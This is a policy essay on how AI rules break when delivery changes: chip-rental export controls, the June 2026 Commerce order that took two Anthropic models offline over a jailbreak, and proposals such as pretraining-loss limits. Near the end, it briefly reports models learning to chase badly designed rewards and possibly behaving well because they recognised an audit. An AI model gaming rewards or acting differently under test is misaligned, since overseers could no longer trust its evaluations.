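| Imports them into China | Licence | Licence |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary buys them | Licence | Licence |
| Rents 2,000 from a Malaysian-owned data centre | No licence | Licence |
| Rents 500 from the same data centre | No licence | No licence for the rental |
| Rents 2,000 in the United States | No licence | Apparently no licence, because nobody has exported the chips |

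Other provisions close the simplest ways around the rule:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot divide a large customer among several buildings.
- If a data centre starts serving such a customer years after it bought the chips, the change of use itself needs a licence.
- Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

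BIS may have little power over a foreign company that bought its chips lawfully, but the threat in the last provision gives it leverage because that company will want the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. New chips for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale. BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these five countries.

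Two gaps remain. A customer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and run a separate job in each, though one large training run would be hard to divide that way. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers. In 2009 providers did not have to ask where a customer came from, but now they must investigate who directly or indirectly owns the customer.

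### The control on closed model weights

BIS had once written a rule that covered models themselves, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It published the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled technology.

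Published weights were exempt. Export rules generally exclude published information, and a licence could hardly keep a file from foreigners once anyone could download it. As a result, a developer might need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign company but not to publish them for the whole world.

The control did not cover API access because API users never receive the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on weights therefore does not affect ordinary users. It would affect a developer's foreign employees who handle the weights, and a developer that copied them to a data centre abroad. The control was a sensible way to stop someone from taking a model, but it did not limit what a foreign user could do with one. Just Security, an online law journal, likewise points out that a foreign adversary may not need the weights if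 the public chatbot will answer its questions.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. BIS did not formally remove the control on weights until the November 2026 rule. By then, it had restricted access to two hosted models without using that control.

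### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models (Reddy 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government would have access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

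Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

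The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that could have given users access to Fable's hacking abilities. On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

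### How a power over exports reached a hosted service

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence, without consulting the public first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad.

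The government did not publish the June letter, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis until Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. The letter cites two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

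For these powers to cover a chatbot, Commerce needs three things to be true:

1. **The model is controlled technology.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter does not identify that item.
2. **Answering a question releases the model.** Otherwise a user abroad has not received an export, and a foreign user in the United States has not received a deemed one.
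3. **The risk justifies a licence for every foreigner.** The military intelligence regulation concerns named countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant.

The second step is the hardest to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* presents an argument against Commerce that starts from a 2016 rule, in which BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release because nothing has been revealed. A Fable user sees an answer, but not the weights or the source code. The three cloud opinions support the same conclusion and were still on BIS's website in June. The House had also passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the agency did not already have it.

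Commerce could answer that access amounts to a slow release because users can distill the model, as American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of doing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters with a comparison to object code. BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct the program's source code.

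A better argument for Commerce, which Rozenshtein raised before the letter was public, is that some of the model's answers are technology. If a model writes working code for a cyberattack and sends it to a user abroad, that code has left the country. But this argument would justify controlling only such answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with essays and spreadsheets. A general ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop dangerous answers, and that was in dispute.

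Commerce would face a further difficulty with Fable because Anthropic had offered it to the general public, and export rules exclude widely available software. If using Fable counts as receiving it, Anthropic could argue that it had already published the model. Otherwise, there was no export.

Courts had little time to review the order. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn it, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied within hours, so the letter achieved its immediate purpose whether or not it was lawful. By contrast, when the Federal Reserve stretched the definition of a bank in the 1980s, the affected firms fought it to the Supreme Court and won.

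### Licensing without a law, or an ordinary emergency power

Critics call the result a licensing system that Congress never approved. Just Security had pointed out that the president could not lawfully create mandatory licensing by executive order without a statute authorizing it. Commerce then restricted two models under an export statute. A critic of the executive order argued on 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that voluntary testing had become involuntary preapproval, since OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request.

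Not all of the critics want less regulation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but calls the June order "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies, which leaves officials to rely on emergency powers and private pressure.

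The administration argued that it had little choice. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix Fable or withdraw it. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's conduct had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

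The public record does not show who was right about the danger. Mayer Brown, although sceptical of the legal theory, thinks the reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Anthropic also added safeguards before the controls ended, which suggests that the earlier safeguards could be improved. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release. The US government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

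The dispute has been harder to resolve because the replacement is also secret. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covers in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). A developer outside the arrangement cannot tell whether its next model needs review, and outsiders have no way to know whether the government treats competitors alike.

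### Whether the old trigger was good enough

The June letter took effect faster than anything in the earlier cases. Anthropic shut off the models the same evening, while the bill on remote access was still in Congress five months after passing the House. A government that believes a hosted model is dangerous will not want to wait for a new statute. Anthropic could comply immediately because it had not published the weights.

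Export law restricts people by nationality, but a jailbreak is dangerous whoever uses it. An American criminal in Ohio could use the same method to attack the same hospital, and no export rule would apply. The order stopped that criminal only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. If the company had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied fully and left Fable running, with the same flaw, for everyone in the United States who was not a foreigner. The Remote Access Security Act would give controls on foreign users a firmer legal basis, but it would not address the same danger from domestic users.

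The chip rule was a more successful extension. It aims to keep computing power from companies in particular countries, so a trigger based on borders and ownership suits it. Chips cross borders, so BIS has something to license even when the customer stays at home. The agency also published the rule, with a numerical threshold that companies can check and object to. The rule on renting AI chips was slower, though, coming four years after the first controls on them. In the meantime, data centres abroad could lawfully rent chips to Chinese companies that could not import them.

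## Ways to write rules that survive a change in delivery

BIS took four years to extend its chip controls to rented computing, and the Commerce Department restricted two hosted models only by stretching an export law. Legislators can try to avoid such fixes by writing rules that cover forms of delivery nobody uses yet. They have several ways to do this, all with drawbacks.

To compare the methods, suppose a software studio trains its own model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lets no outsider use it. Clients in Europe and the United States send a written brief to a project manager and pay a fixed price. A week later they receive a finished program, written by the studio's AI agents. No client has an account, sends the model a question or learns its name. The studio earns $300 million a year.

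No current AI law explicitly covers this arrangement. Under California and New York law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, but the studio's clients arguably use only the finished programs. The studio also earns less than $500 million, the threshold for the two states' duties on internal use. EU law comes closer to covering the arrangement, because Recital 97's exception for internal processes doesn't apply to work that is essential to a service for others. But a recital cannot override the articles, which leave the question open.

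### When to decide in advance

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, explained in his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* when it is better to settle such questions early. He distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the legislature decides before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

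A rule costs more to write, since somebody has to work out the right content at the start. A standard costs more to use, since drivers have to guess what a court will think or pay a lawyer to guess for them. A rule therefore pays for itself if enough similar cases arise:

C_rule − C_standard < n × (a_standard − a_rule)

Here *C* is the cost of writing the law, *a* is the cost of applying it to one case, and *n* is the number of cases.

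Suppose an agency would spend $3 million on a detailed rule about model releases and $0.5 million on a general standard. Each release costs the company and the agency $50,000 in legal work under the rule and $150,000 under the standard. The rule makes up for its higher drafting cost after 25 releases, which takes 15 months if ten companies each release two models a year. But if developers switch to a new form of delivery after a year, the rule has governed only 20 releases and the agency has to write another one.

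The formula leaves out harm, which can matter more than legal fees. A company can change a chatbot's warnings after a court finds them inadequate, but a later ruling cannot bring back dangerous weights that a developer has published. It therefore makes sense to decide cases like the second in advance, even if they are rare.

### Functional definitions

A functional definition describes what a product or service does and leaves out how it reaches the customer. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for connected devices and software, defines a product with digital elements in Article 3 as the hardware or software "and its remote data processing solutions". Remote processing counts if the manufacturer designed or was responsible for the software that does it, and if the product could not perform "one of its functions" without it.

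For example, the maker of a smart lock that opens from a phone might move the code that checks the user's identity from the lock to its own server. The lock then can't open by phone without that server, so the server's software remains part of the product. The maker's advertising website is not part of the product, because the lock works without it.

A clause like this would have been useful in the GPL, whose duty to share source code disappeared when a program moved to a server. But the clause covers a server only if the server supports a product. A payroll service that customers use entirely through a browser normally falls outside the Act, and the EU regulates many cloud services under a separate cybersecurity law. Companies and regulators will also have to argue about what counts as a function.

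Such a definition would not cover the studio, because its model does essential work before delivery but the finished program runs without it. A legislature could write a broader definition, such as "supplying a model's abilities to others by any means", much as the phrase "any device or process" helped to cover Aereo. That would include the studio, but also every accountant who drafts a client's report with a rented chatbot. The legislature would then need an exception for people who did not train the model, and probably more exceptions later.

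### Anti-avoidance clauses

Legislators can keep a precise definition and forbid companies from restructuring to avoid it. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates very large online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The Act presumes that a service is important enough to regulate if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, though its owner must also pass a financial test. Article 13(1) forbids a company to split a service "in order to circumvent" these thresholds. The owner of a marketplace with 60 million monthly users therefore cannot avoid regulation by splitting it into two with 30 million each.

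Article 13(1) covers companies that are not yet gatekeepers, which is the power the Federal Reserve lacked over nonbank banks.

Article 13(4) covers companies that are already gatekeepers. It bans any behaviour, including interface design, that undermines effective compliance, "regardless of whether that behaviour is of a contractual, commercial or technical nature". The European Commission does not have to prove a motive under this paragraph. If a gatekeeper breaks it, the Commission can open proceedings and specify what the company must do.

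This creates uncertainty, because a gatekeeper that redesigns a service for security reasons cannot be sure that officials will accept the explanation. Article 13(1) is instead hard to enforce, because the Commission must show why a company split its service, and a company with competent lawyers will have documented a commercial reason.

Neither kind of clause would do much about the studio, which is not avoiding anything because it has sold finished programs since its first day. An anti-avoidance clause is a poor remedy for drift. The result might be different for an established developer that closed its API the month a new duty began and then offered the same customers finished work. The timing would be evidence of motive under a clause like Article 13(1), though motive would not matter under one like Article 13(4).

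### Delegated updating and designation

Legislators can also let an agency adjust the law. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models in two ways.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks in response to developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change within three months and can extend that period by another three.

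Under Articles 51(1) and 52(4), the Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output
- capabilities, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools
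- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The Commission can amend this list too. A provider can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months.

These powers suit a technology in which compute has become a weaker guide. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. But developers find it harder to plan when officials can change their duties, and a power achieves little if officials don't use it. The American council, for instance, has no nonbank firms under designation.

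The Commission can decide which general-purpose models carry the heavier duties, but it cannot amend the definition of placing a model on the market. The studio's model is already above the compute threshold, so designating it would add nothing. Its count of registered users would be zero, however many clients depended on its work. It would still be unclear whether the studio's form of delivery counts as placing the model on the market. To settle that, the legislature would have to let the Commission add new forms of supply to the definition, as it can already add purposes to the high-risk list.

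Congress could give an American agency the same power. The Supreme Court ruled against deferring to agencies in 2024, but it still accepted that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, within constitutional limits.

### Regulating the developer as a firm

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a larger change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. They would place duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models and give less weight to the features of any one model. The duties could apply once a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development passes a set amount.

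Proponents of company-level rules argue that much of the danger comes from what a company does across all its models, including how it guards weights and research secrets, which staff can give an internal model new permissions, and what it does when a test goes wrong. A duty to manage these matters well does not depend on a model's release. It also continues to apply if the company switches from large training runs to reinforcement learning, or from selling an API to selling finished work. Bank regulation is a precedent, since inspectors examine the whole bank and not just each loan. Applying the duty only above a high spending threshold would exempt universities and start-ups.

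California's SB 53 already has a $500 million test of this kind, although the test measures revenue and applies alongside a compute threshold. It counts a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", so a company can't avoid the test by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales.

The most serious objection is that a small firm may build a strong model. If a law covered only companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on research, a laboratory that spends $50 million, distils a leading model and improves it with reinforcement learning would have no duties, even if its model could help someone attack a hospital. Defenders can answer that the first company to reach a dangerous ability will usually be one of the biggest spenders, so regulators would see the danger before cheaper copies appeared. That is probably true, but regulators would still have no authority over the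 copies.

A spending test also covers some of the wrong companies. A carmaker might spend $2 billion on driver-assistance software without posing any of the risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan. A legislature could exclude it by also asking what kind of model a company trains, which is compatible with their proposal. If a firm must be large *and* have a frontier model, it can avoid the law by failing either condition, as firms did when Congress defined a bank as an institution that both took demand deposits and made commercial loans. If either condition is enough, the law is harder to avoid but covers many more firms.

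The studio is too small for SB 53's main duties to apply. A company with $50 billion in revenue that sold finished programs in the same way would have to manage the risks of its internal models, whether or not its clients counted as users. Firm-based rules therefore hold up very well when delivery changes, as long as the firm is large.

### Duties that begin before release

How a model is delivered matters less if legal duties begin before delivery. Some already do, such as the EU's two-week deadline for reporting that a model will cross the compute threshold. Dario Amodei wants to go much further, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a more general pacing of the frontier.

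*AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), describes how such rules could work. A company would have to produce a risk assessment each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as release. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

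Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety and security work can continue. Amodei called the wait an experiment that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

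The duty depends on what the company does with the model, so it applies whether or not customers ever get access. The drawback is that officials have to classify work inside a research laboratory. Using the new model to fix a bug in the training software is arguably capabilities research. If the model finds mislabelled training data, correcting it could make the next model both safer and more capable. Someone must also decide when a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, possibly before testing is finished.

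Even identifying what to regulate is difficult. Kwon and Casper doubt that a check at any single point, such as a periodic audit, can capture the combined risk of internal systems that call on other AI systems and change the code those systems rely on. Amodei's evaluators would help because they would have employee-like access. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but a law could not rely on each company to choose whom to admit.

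Others object that the wait is too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a very dangerous system. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because the company's previous model can keep doing research during each wait. Amodei's longer period of 60 to 90 days might give evaluators time to find a serious fault, but two weeks looks more like a trial of the procedure, which is roughly how Anthropic describes it.

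The studio would have to produce a risk assessment when it started training if the law counted it as a frontier company. The waiting period would apply only if the studio used the model to build a better one, so it would not affect the studio's work for clients.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

A rule that begins during training needs something to measure at that stage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a candidate on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

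L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

The model predicts each of *N* tokens in turn, and *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave three tokens 50%, 25% and 12.5%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or 1.39. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. Here it is 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

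Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a stated milestone. He expects important new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that the company's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

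Loss has advantages over training compute. It reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not. It also covers many abilities in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Like compute, it does not change when a company moves a model from an API to another form of delivery.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

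| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), says loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The scores come from a competitor of OpenAI, but all four models compared are OpenAI's, so any bias against the company should affect them all.

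Kaplan's next reason is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. It can change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let its data drift away from the style of the test text. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it, which economists call Goodhart's law, after the same Charles Goodhart who described the boundary problem in finance.

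Kaplan's warning that a cap on pretraining would shift effort to reinforcement learning draws on Anthropic's experience. The company runs thousands of practice environments for that stage, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. As Kaplan admits, this is weak evidence that larger models behave better, since the largest model was also the best at recognising a test and may have behaved well for that reason. Stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because it lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

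Companies' figures are also not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Regulators could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters and using the same passage for everyone, but they would have to keep that passage out of every company's training data.

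Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes similar criticisms but still wants every leading developer to publish its loss, because the trend within one company is informative even if levels can't be compared across companies. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. For the limits themselves, he would add tests of the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are a better basis for a rule, although most of the results would arrive only after training.

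The studio could comply with a limit on loss and still worry a regulator. It needs a model that writes software very well, which reinforcement learning can provide, and has no reason to care how well the model predicts ordinary text. A voluntary agreement also wouldn't bind the studio unless it joined, and it is not among the laboratories discussing the idea.

### The case against anticipation

All these methods require legislators to prepare for something they have not seen, and they may guess wrong. In January 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the main AI laws were written on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would remain the route to better models, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. The warning was sound, since nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages after pretraining,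 according to Mowshowitz's reading of the new data. But a legislature that responded by dropping pretraining from its rules would have been wrong again within about a year, when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve at its fastest recorded rate.

The EU had a similar experience while drafting the AI Act, which, according to Meyers and colleagues, began as a law about systems and the companies that provide them. When ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds. Meyers and colleagues would prefer general principles for cooperation between companies, with the AI Office issuing guidance on the details. In Kaplow's terms, that is a standard that officials gradually turn into rules. It adapts more easily, but companies face more legal uncertainty until the office issues that guidance.

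Broad wording can also burden people who pose little danger. The Commission's first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2022, exempted free software only outside "commercial activity", and the groups behind Python and Eclipse feared that non-profit projects would have to meet a manufacturer's obligations. The final Act gave organisations that support such software lighter obligations and exempted them from fines. The objectors were well organised and noticed the problem in time, but people who will use a form of delivery that does not exist yet cannot lobby for an exception.

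Waiting has some value because it lets legislators learn which problem they have. Suppose either of two new forms of delivery might become common, with equal odds, and a detailed rule for the wrong one would waste $40 million. Choosing today would then waste $20 million on average. Waiting a year is better if the delay would allow $5 million of harm, but worse if it would allow $500 million of harm or the release of weights that nobody can take back.

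Legislators can also start with a reporting rule and decide on further duties later. The rule could require any company that trains a model above some level of compute or capability to tell a regulator that the model exists and what the company uses it for. The studio could comply with a short filing. If many such studios later appeared, the legislature would know how many there were and what they did, and could then decide whether selling finished work should carry the same duties as selling access to a model.
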